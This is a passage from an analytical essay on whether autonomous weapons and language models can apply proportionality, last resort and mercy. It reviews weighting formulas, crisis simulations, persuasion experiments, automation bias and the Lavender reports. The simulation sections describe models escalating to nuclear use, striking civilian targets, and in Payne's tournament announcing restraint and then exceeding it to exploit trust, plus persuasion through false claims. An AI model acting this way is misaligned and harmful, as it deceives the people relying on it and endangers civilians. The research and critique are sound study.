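An earlier experiment, published in 2016 and summarised by the same institute, suggests how much those intuitions matter. Researchers gave each of 331 practising lawyers and legal academics one of sixteen versions of a plan for a targeted killing. The versions varied in the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm to people's rights. The experts responded sensibly to these differences, and hawks and doves adjusted their answers in much the same way. But hawks were more likely to judge a plan proportionate,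 with an average probability of 90.9 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent for centrists and 52.1 per cent for doves.

Legal training protects people from some errors. *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, by van Aaken, reports an experiment in which the wording of a case hardly changed judges' decisions. The experiment concerned constitutional law, where courts weigh a public aim against an individual's rights. But judges who all resist misleading wording may still disagree about the case.

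### What a machine should copy

Averaging the experts' answers would be a poor choice because a few extremely high answers in the samples would determine the result. The median is safer, but it depends on which experts are asked. If planners expected the attack on the headquarters to kill 100 civilians, a machine that used the academics' median answer would allow it, while one that used the officers' median would not.

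An army could instead match the machine to one trusted person, as DARPA's triage programme does. But people differ in how many civilian deaths they would accept, so the army could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing the right person. A government could also set the weight itself and publish it, but the machine would then be applying a policy, not determining what the law requires. A government also seems unlikely to publish how many foreign civilian deaths it would accept to destroy a headquarters.

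The best argument for reducing proportionality to a calculation anyway is consistency. Statman and colleagues connect part of the disagreement to "psychic numbing", the way people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises. A formula with a fixed *w* gives the hundredth death the same weight as the first. In that respect, using a formula could be more humane to the victims of a large attack than relying on a compassionate officer's judgment, provided that *w* was high enough.

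A more cautious design would use only what the experts agree on. In their 2019 report, Statman and colleagues write that experts converge when the harm is tiny or enormous compared with the advantage, so a machine could block an attack that nearly every expert would call excessive and leave the rest to a person. For doubtful cases, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan consider a general policy of not attacking, but note that restraint can also lead to deaths if it leaves civilians open to an enemy attack. They suggest that states might adopt this policy only in conflicts that do not threaten their existence. Governments at war often say that their existence is at stake, so whether a machine with this rule held back would depend on what its government claimed.

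Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who responded to the experiment, thinks it is a mistake to look for the right number. He reads the rule mainly as a duty of care: commanders must gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible and investigate afterwards. According to Cohen, international criminal courts have convicted people under the rule only where they had failed to take precautions. Software is well suited to checking that precautions have been taken. For example, it can block a weapon's release unless somebody has looked at the building within the past hour. This requires no value for *w*. But a commander could take every precaution and still kill far too many people for a minor target, so the duty of care cannot entirely replace the judgement about whether the harm is excessive.

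*In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical response to the experiment, also gives up on finding a number. It argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to offer practical guidance, and proposes viewing the rule through virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character instead of from rules or results. One would then ask what a decent commander would do. This brings humanity back into the test but makes it harder to program.

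### Weights from simulations

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to produce the weights automatically so that commanders can explore far more simulated situations than people could judge one by one. A person would design the ethical measures, the software would weight them by how much they vary across the simulated situations, and a person would then choose among the final options.

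Their example is an autonomous weapon facing enemy armoured vehicles. It has a score for force protection, which stands for the military advantage of firing, and one for proportionality, where a higher score means that firing is more acceptable. The software compares two families of situations:

| | Force protection, mean (variance) | Proportionality, mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
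| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

The first method calculates how each measure's variance divides between the scenarios. For force protection, 74 per cent falls in scenario 1 and 26 per cent in scenario 2. For proportionality, the shares are 20 and 80 per cent. The method then calculates the entropy of each pair, a quantity from information theory that is highest when the shares are equal, and uses it to set the weights at 0.54 for force protection and 0.46 for proportionality. Scenario 1 then scores 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94 and scenario 2 scores 8.92, so the software ranks scenario 1 as the better one in which to use the weapon, although its proportionality score is much worse.

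Another method adds an expert's opinion. The expert expected shares of 70 and 30 per cent for force protection, and 10 and 90 for proportionality. The method gives a measure more weight the further the simulation departs from the expert's expectation, so proportionality gets a weight of 0.93 and force protection 0.07. Scenario 1 now scores 4.77 and scenario 2 scores 9.86, which reverses the ranking. Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement is important, and the example supports that.

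But neither method measures how much proportionality matters. If the expert had correctly predicted shares of 20 and 80 per cent, the second method would have given proportionality no weight, because the simulation's results would not have been surprising. The first method contradicts its designers' reasoning. They say that a measure deserves less weight if its variance is similar for every option, but entropy is highest in that case. If the variance of proportionality had been 1.0 in both scenarios, its weight would have risen from 0.46 to 0.55.

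The reasoning is more troubling than the slip. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties stay high in every scenario, they contribute less to the decision and should count for less. This makes some sense for ranking options, since a harm that is the same in all of them doesn't affect the ranking, but not for deciding whether to attack at all. If every available strike would kill hundreds of civilians for little gain, the law forbids all of them.

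The method also assumes that the weapon already has a reliable proportionality score, which nobody knows how to calculate. Adding that score to force protection counts the military advantage twice, because a proportionality judgement already includes it. It also lets a large advantage make up for a failed proportionality test. The example is only an illustration, with 1,200 numbers drawn from a distribution and no known civilians near the vehicles. Still, Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the approach to decide whether to fire, with or without an expert's opinion.

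### Measuring ethical difficulty

The US Department of Defense partly funded that work through a subcontract to the University of New South Wales. The university also holds one of the seven contracts in DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme, which does not build weapons, aims to develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to deal with it. It uses software that generates many variations of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty.

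Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said when DARPA announced the contracts, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". According to The New Republic, DARPA's 2024 budget request included $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025. A philosopher from a rejected team complained to the magazine that the money for working out the ethics of AI weapons had gone to a company that would make them. Peter Asaro objected that ethics is not quantitative, because people develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by making bad decisions and learning from them. The law professor Rebecca Crootof, a visiting scholar at DARPA, replied that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

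Asaro's objection is stronger against building a moral machine than against measuring difficulty. One could measure difficulty by how much experts disagree, and the attack on the headquarters would count as very hard. A weapon could hand such cases to a person without anyone choosing a *w*. Measuring readiness is harder because grading decisions requires some view of which ones are good. DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme, but a weapon can follow that intent perfectly and still make bad decisions if the commander is willing to kill too many people.

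### Language models and the law of war

Researchers have also begun to test language models on these decisions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and found large differences in how well they followed the rules. This is a reasonable way to test models on clear rules, such as the ban on bombing hospitals, but it is less useful for doubtful cases, where experts would not agree on the correct answers.

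Drinkall studied how models behave in a longer crisis. In each simulation, a single model ran six imaginary countries, which chose from 30 possible actions over 14 turns. Three models each went through 30 simulations. Gemini 2.5 attacked at least one purely civilian target in about a sixth of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Llama 3.1 in two-thirds. The models also chose deadlier strikes over time. The average expected deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a port or power station, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

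All three models are old, and Drinkall presents the death figures only to compare them. Each figure is an average of three historical attacks, so a strike on a railway station always counts as 30 deaths, whether at midnight or in the rush hour. More importantly for proportionality, the targets have no score for military advantage, so the simulation can show that a model accepts more civilian deaths over time, but not whether the military advantage justifies them.

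*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed test, gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and asked each for a plan of action. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of the instances where a legal limit applied, and the small model Llama-3.2-3B in 31 per cent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total. The larger commercial models rarely made crude errors, but they sometimes misjudged proportionality when a plan had several competing aims. Reasoning step by step before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, mainly because the models then wrote down the legal limits before choosing a plan.

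Models did worse when the researchers removed information. If a scenario no longer mentioned terrain or nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, models often just compared those, without asking for more information or becoming more cautious. A formula has the same weakness because it counts unreported harm as zero.

Three military law experts turned the principle of proportionality into a fixed checklist, and three language models used it to score each plan. Two of these judges were also the highest-scoring models in the test, so some of the plans they scored were their own. The checklist brought the model judges closer to human experts, raising agreement from 71.1 to 88.9 per cent on a sample of 27 scenarios.

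However, the experts Claude agreed with shared a method, and its checklist serves the same function as *w*. Li and colleagues say the checklist draws on established case precedents, but if Cohen is right, courts have set very few precedents on how many deaths are too many. Three other experts could have written a stricter checklist, which would have changed Claude's 92 per cent agreement rate.

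## Whether a machine would look for a peaceful way out

The proportionality rule applies to an attack that somebody has already proposed. The rule of last resort requires someone to look for a way to avoid the attack. It binds police strictly and also applies to governments deciding on war. An officer facing a man with a knife in a kitchen can talk to him, back out and close the door, or wait for a colleague who speaks his language. Whether any of these would work depends on what the man does next, so last resort is harder to specify than a ban on bombing hospitals.

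### What the designer has to supply

Software chooses among the actions its designers gave it. If those actions don't include talking, waiting or accepting surrender, the software will never select them, even if it calculates perfectly.

The system also has to forecast how people will respond. An offer of talks is worth making only if the other side might accept it, and that may depend on who makes the offer. Human Rights Watch points out that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, and that the machine could wrongly classify their fear as a threat. A forecast based on how people respond to police officers could therefore be wrong when they face a machine instead.

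The designer also has to decide how much a later settlement is worth. Suppose that capturing a hill today is worth 20 points and a settlement in ten days would be worth 50. Designers of reinforcement-learning systems routinely discount future rewards. At a discount of 10 per cent a day, the settlement is worth only 50 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 17 points, today. If the designer instead ignored rewards more than a week away, it would be worth nothing. In both cases the machine would take the hill, even though no one had told it to prefer fighting.

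### Acting on a warning

A simple example shows how much depends on these choices. A system receives a warning of an attack, and the warning is real with probability *p*. Acting on a false alarm costs 100, mostly in lives. Waiting reveals the truth, but costs 20 if the warning was real, because the defence starts late. The average losses are

acting now: 100(1 − *p*)

waiting: 20*p*

Waiting is better when 20*p* is less than 100(1 − *p*), which means *p* is below about 0.83. Below that threshold, the system should wait even if the warning is probably real.

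Now suppose the designers left out waiting, so that the system can only act or dismiss the warning, and that dismissing a real one costs 100. Acting then becomes the better choice as soon as *p* passes 0.5. Or suppose they kept waiting but did not count deaths on the other side, which make up 90 of the 100 points. A false alarm now costs only 10, and waiting is better only when *p* is below a third. With *p* at 0.6, the three versions compare as follows:

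| Version | Loss from acting | Loss from the alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 40 | 12 (waiting) | Wait |
| Waiting left out | 40 | 60 (dismissing) | Act |
| Other side's deaths not counted | 4 | 12 (waiting) | Act |

All three versions use the same evidence and minimise their losses correctly, so checking only the arithmetic would reveal nothing wrong with the two that attack.

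The full version does not always favour waiting either. If waiting could let the enemy destroy a country's missiles on the ground, the loss from waiting might be 400 instead of 20, and the system should act once *p* passes 0.2. Waiting also doesn't always reveal the truth. Someone has to estimate these losses for each situation, and a government that fears a surprise attack will probably estimate them differently from its neighbours.

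### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring a new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later put the odds at about even. Ground radar never picked up any missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

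With *p* at 0.5, acting in the example above loses 50 on average and waiting loses 10, so Petrov's decision was sound even if he was as unsure as he said. He reasoned that the Americans would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. He may also have thought of the people who would die, but these two reasons were judgements about evidence and did not depend on compassion. An engineer could program both but would have to think of them beforehand, while Petrov came up with them within minutes, with an alarm going off.

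Petrov's story is weaker evidence for human restraint than people often claim. He could not launch anything. His superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody knows whether a report of a real attack would have led to war. He believed that another officer on that shift would have raised the alarm. Selection bias is also a problem, because an officer who dismissed a real attack would not have become a hero. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, raises a similar doubt about nuclear restraint in general. People have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and every crisis between great powers in that time happened to end without their use.

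### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers study how machines might act in a crisis by having language models play governments. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early experiment that later studies build on. In each simulation, one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. They ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting situations, for a total of 150 simulations.

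No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any starting situation. All of them built up their armed forces, although the simulation let them disarm and rewarded it with benefits such as political stability. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions. But nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and it justified one of them with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

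The escalation score in this experiment gives each peaceful action −2 points, each act of posturing 4 and each nuclear attack 60. A country therefore needs two peaceful actions to cancel one act of posturing, and 30 to cancel one nuclear attack. The score is a reasonable measure of danger, but a high score does not prove that a model neglected diplomacy. The prompts also gave the countries conflicting goals, and some countries wanted to change the world order. Rivera and colleagues warn that such details probably affected the results.

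Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested how much a prompt can change a model's behavior. They reran the neutral scenario ten times for each setting with one small model, Mistral-7B. In one version, they added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, telling the model to write down its private thoughts about how to de-escalate before it acted. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, and the model stopped launching nuclear attacks. An instruction to balance goals against risks lowered the score to 4.61. Making the model's output less random, without any new instruction, lowered it to 3.33.

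Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But the operator chooses the prompt, as with the triage settings, and a ministry that wants a tougher adviser can leave out the de-escalation instructions. Even with those instructions, escalation scores rose during the 14 days. The study also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so it cannot show whether they found a good way out of a conflict or simply did less.

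### Comparisons with people

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared three models with 214 national security experts, who played a crisis game in 48 teams. In the game, an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The players advised the US president on rules for a new AI weapon, and in the second round they had to respond after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

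In the first round, the models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

The models were much worse at imitating disagreements between people. When Lamparth and colleagues told them to play a team of pacifists or of aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices did not change significantly. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". This matters for using force only as a last resort, because it often takes a dissenter to ask whether anyone has tried talking to the other side.

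The president's instructions listed three priorities in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. Including this list made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels and made the other two models less likely to hold fire, even though the third priority was to avoid escalation. One plausible explanation is that the first two priorities concern only the American side, and an instruction to avoid escalation may have little effect when it comes third. Similarly, waiting looked worse in the warning example when the other side's deaths did not count.

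### A nuclear game that punishes concessions

Payne's February 2026 study produced the most alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of these were concessions or withdrawals, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

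Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The first figure covers every action at or above a certain level of escalation, and a threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited nuclear strike, so some of those games may have included a threat but no strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents. The games had no matching rule for accidents that reduced escalation.

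The rules gave the models little reason to concede. Each turn, the side that escalated further took territory from the other, in proportion to the gap between their actions. Proposing a ceasefire counted as less escalatory than doing nothing, so a country that proposed one while its opponent attacked would lose territory. A game could end in a knockout, a surrender, mutual destruction or a count of territory when time ran out, but not in a negotiated settlement.

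The prompts pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, backing down would lead allies to defect. Another included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A model that planned a milder action than it expected from its opponent had to explain why this was strategically optimal, while one that planned an equal or stronger action had to explain only why it accepted the risk. Someone who had never heard of nuclear weapons might play the same way after reading the rules.

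Yet the rules cannot explain everything, because the three models behaved differently under them. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely reached the level of nuclear use. When it played itself in one of these games, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game lasted all 40 turns although one side was slowly losing territory. This restraint comes close to what last resort requires, but it was a losing strategy in this tournament, where GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. A defence ministry that chose its adviser by win rate would have rejected GPT-5.2 because of its restraint, even though a humane adviser needs that quality.

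With a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in every game and won six of eight. This fits the example of the hill, because a deadline leaves no later time for a settlement. However, the deadline games also had different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

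### What happens with other rules

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, makes it easier to judge how much the game mattered. It has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them on escalation, and about 380,000 answers from eight models. The researchers do not support letting models make nuclear decisions, and most nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep people in control of them. But models may still influence the advice leaders receive.

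Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Both this study and Payne's included GPT-5.2. In this study, it faced no opponent, had no territory to lose and gave a single answer to each question. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the gap between their results suggests that the design of the game caused much of the nuclear use in Payne's tournament.

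Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together made up 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE and 23 per cent from GLM, both Chinese models. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share significantly for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. The country being advised mattered more. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies rather than bias.

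The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat once and a conventional one when asked again, its recommendation does not show that peaceful means have run out.

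The study's main weakness as a test of last resort is its list of possible answers. The escalation questions offered two kinds of conventional action, two kinds of nuclear action and "no escalation". Negotiating on conditions, sending a private signal and asking for more information were not separate options, so the results do not show whether a model would open talks or do nothing.

The researchers checked this by adding "None of the above" to a small sample of questions. On arms control, where GLM and Gemini had refused to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time in the main study, models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Some of the earlier refusals may therefore have occurred because the list didn't include conditional cooperation. On escalation, models chose the new option in only 12 of 64 answers. Experts reviewed the proposed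 alternatives on all subjects and found that most were close to the model's usual answer. Of the rest, eight were milder and four were harsher.

Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these studies. The problem with the options would remain with any model, however capable.

### Talking someone down

UN standards for police recommend training in persuasion, negotiation and mediation, because officers often resolve a standoff by appealing to someone's reason, emotions and interests. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 that there was currently "little prospect" of developing an autonomous weapon that could do this the way a person can.

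Evidence from the following year makes that claim look too confident, at least where it concerns talking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

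In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by about 21 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

The AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. It wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This matters in a standoff because a frightened man behind a door will not read 300 words at a time. Still, a machine that matches champion debaters at their own length and speed may well persuade better than a tired officer at the end of a shift.

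The AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This hardly matters to police, because someone who puts down a gun does not have to stay persuaded for months. It matters more for a ceasefire, which has to hold even when one side starts to think it could win.

None of this evidence comes from a standoff. The participants were paid volunteers who typed to a stranger in safety, and the researchers say that other persuaders, such as experienced negotiators, might do better than those they tested. Nobody in the experiments was drunk or suicidal, and the AI did not control a weapon. The Human Rights Watch claim is about a weapon, and people may not trust reassurance from a machine that is aiming at them. A better test would have AI systems and trained police negotiators talk by telephone to actors playing people in crisis, and would count how many surrendered.

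Persuasion can also work through falsehoods. In the experiments on opinions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A machine might end one siege by falsely promising a man that he will not go to prison, but anyone in a later siege who had heard about the broken promise would have less reason to believe a similar one.

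### Ability and inclination

A machine that can talk people out of violence will not necessarily try to. The AI in these experiments argued for the positions the researchers assigned to it. It could presumably use the same skill to persuade a crowd to go home or a government to attack.

In Payne's tournament, the models used social skill to try to win. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84 per cent of the time. Once it escalated further, it usually did more than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a way to build trust and then exploit it. The models also analysed their opponents' fears and reputations in detail, as a mediator must, but used the analysis to decide when to strike.

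A weapon that could talk might persuade a soldier to come out of a cellar and then shoot him. Killing someone through a false offer to accept their surrender is treachery under the law of war, and a more persuasive weapon would be more effective at it. A persuasive language model is therefore not enough to meet the requirement of last resort. The system must also give up an available advantage when talks have a reasonable chance of success, and abide by any agreement it makes.

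Researchers could test whether a model would look for a peaceful way out by running a crisis game in which a sudden attack brings a quick gain, but both sides do better through a settlement that takes many turns to reach. The models would need separate options for waiting, asking for information, talking and accepting surrender. If a model kept choosing these options without being told to be peaceful, even when its opponent sometimes cheated, that would be evidence that it is disposed to seek peace. Its results against opponents that cheat would also show whether it is too easily exploited for an army to use.

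### When war costs less

A weapon that tried every alternative before firing could still make peace less likely by making governments more willing to go to war in the first place. Democracies hesitate to fight partly because voters dislike seeing their soldiers die. If robots do the fighting, fewer soldiers die and that restraint weakens. Even Heller finds this objection to autonomous weapons persuasive, and he considers it the strongest one.

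Heller thinks critics understate the problem. Experiments in two Western countries found that public support for military action also falls as foreign civilian deaths rise, regardless of the civilians' religion or the action's chance of success. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, as he expects, they would remove some of that restraint too. Weapons that better followed the rules for fighting humanely would therefore make it easier to choose war.

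The warning example works the same way. If more precise weapons reduce the harm of a mistaken attack from 100 to 20, waiting is better only when *p* is below 0.5 instead of 0.83. A government could then reasonably attack on much weaker evidence, so more precise weapons might not reduce the total harm. If each war killed 1,000 civilians instead of 5,000 but a government fought six wars instead of one, 6,000 would die instead of 5,000. Nobody knows the actual numbers, and the experiments that Heller cites measure public opinion, which governments sometimes ignore.

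Heller does not think the objection justifies a ban. A ban would discourage war by keeping soldiers' lives at risk, including those of soldiers defending a country like Ukraine, who did not choose to fight. The objection would also count against high-altitude bombing, drones and even sniper rifles, since they all protect their users. This second reply is weaker, because a new weapon can make war easier to start even if older ones already have. The first is hard to answer, though Heller accepts that it does not remove the problem. He calls the choice between making war more humane and making it rarer a tragedy in which both sides are right.

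## Whether human control keeps compassion in the decision

Many governments promise that a person will stay in control of lethal force. How much compassion that preserves depends on the person's circumstances. Trevelyan could see the German on the heath, had a moment to think and could let him go without fear of punishment. If he had instead been in an office with a list of names, each scored by a computer, and a superior asking why he had approved so few, he would still have been in control but would not have known about the sunrise.

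### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when better evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it with a simulated flight in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). All the volunteers had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed, its users did worse than the other volunteers, missing problems it didn't report and following its wrong instructions although the gauges contradicted them.

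Experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's wrong suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to about 46 per cent.

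Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested something closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. One image reappeared without its mark, and they had to identify it from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answers. They usually did so when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than chance.

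Deferring to the robot was reasonable in that experiment, because participants had only a glimpse to judge from and no reason to think its advice was random. The participants were not soldiers, and nobody could die. But an officer in a hurry is in a similar position if he knows little about a target and assumes that the software has better information.

Training may reduce over-reliance on AI, though a little training can increase it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

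None of these studies tested mercy. A radiologist who overrules bad advice is correcting a mistake, but advice to shoot the German at Anzio would have been lawful and factually correct. The officer might find sparing him easier than correcting an error, because he would not have to dispute the machine's report. He might also find it harder, because he could not give a reason that his superiors would recognise. Researchers could test this by having officers review lawful targets with and without a machine's recommendation, and counting how many they spare in each case.

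### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known account of such reviews in wartime is *"Lavender"* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham about software called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and being little more than "a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the software was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

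At 20 seconds each, a single officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. Thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in the same time, so the number of names alone does not explain such short reviews. Officers also told Abraham that their superiors kept pressing them for more targets.

Checking that a target is a man can catch one kind of error, but it gives the officer no reason to spare him. The check doesn't show whether he is armed or whether he is asleep beside his children. Abraham reports that the army often attacked these men at home because they were easier to find there, so the circumstances most likely to make someone hesitate were often present.

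The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but less over the reviews, because an army can require an independent examination and still allow it to last 20 seconds. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and only the army's records could show how long a typical review took.

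The Guardian published testimony in which one of the officers reported trusting a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. The officer explained that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." Heller could quote the first remark to support his case against grieving and angry soldiers, while Renic and Schwarz could quote the second to support their fear that machines will make killing easier.

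A human check can work when somebody takes the time. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that an Israeli intelligence officer had looked into a spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, that was the only incriminating evidence in several people's files. It listed at least 1,000 students taking exams. The officer worried that younger colleagues, under pressure to find targets quickly, would jump to conclusions. The military told the AP that AI made its intelligence work more accurate and that officers independently examined the targets.

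The pressure on reviewers is likely to grow. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that the United States relied on AI to select targets for its 2026 air strikes on Iran, and that this let it hit an unprecedented number in a short time. An army that finds targets ten times as fast needs ten times as many reviewers to give each target the same attention.

Reviewers also need to be free to say no. American drone pilots in Afghanistan knew that nobody would discipline them for bringing their bombs home. An officer may have to explain why he rejected a computer's recommendation, but not why he approved one. If he spares a man who later kills someone, a log will show who let the man go. An army could require a written reason for each approval too, but that would slow attacks, and armies usually buy the software for speed.

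### Control at the time of attack

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC call for meaningful human control to rule out this kind of formality. Such control keeps more compassion in the decision than the other available remedies, if the person sees the target shortly before the attack and can still call it off. Stigler's decision to spare the American bomber depended on both conditions.

Weaker forms of human control keep less compassion in the decision. Under the ICRC's limits on targets, area and duration, a commander might approve an hour's search of a valley for armoured vehicles. He remains responsible for the attack and can call off the search if he hears that families are fleeing through the valley. But he will not see a crew that has climbed out of its vehicle to cook breakfast.

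Human control at the time of attack needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and trained people who are free to do the work. It is also slow. A ship cannot wait for someone to review each incoming missile before defending itself, although compassion is not at stake when the target is a missile. The delay is more serious when two armies hunt each other's soldiers with drones and only one of them waits for human approval.

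Armies could at least measure whether their reviewers are paying attention. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and record which screeners notice them. An army could similarly add false targets to a reviewer's list, as long as the system blocked the strike whenever someone approved one. A reviewer who approved most of them would not be exercising control, whatever the rules required. The test could also include lawful targets whom there was a strong reason to spare, though an army would first have to decide that it wanted its officers to notice such reasons.

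### Certification before release

Heller would have people certify a weapon before an army uses it, instead of controlling each attack. Certifiers can spend months on a decision, which someone reviewing an attack cannot. They are not under fire, and they can consult lawyers, doctors and people who have lived through air strikes. They could refuse to certify a sentry weapon that did not fire a warning burst at lone, unarmed soldiers.

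Certification can therefore preserve compassion as a policy but, like Arkin's rules, only in cases that somebody thought of in advance.

Thorough testing also takes many trials. Suppose that a weapon wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 civilians it encounters. It has about a 90 per cent chance of making no mistakes in a test with 100 civilians, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The encounters would have to resemble the war in which the army will use the weapon. The testers would have to start again after any software update that might affect its targeting.

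Some testing is necessary under any remedy, because a person controlling an untested weapon cannot know what it will do. Certification is a poor substitute for human control when mercy matters, but a good one when mercy is rarely at issue, as with a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles.

### A machine that can only refuse

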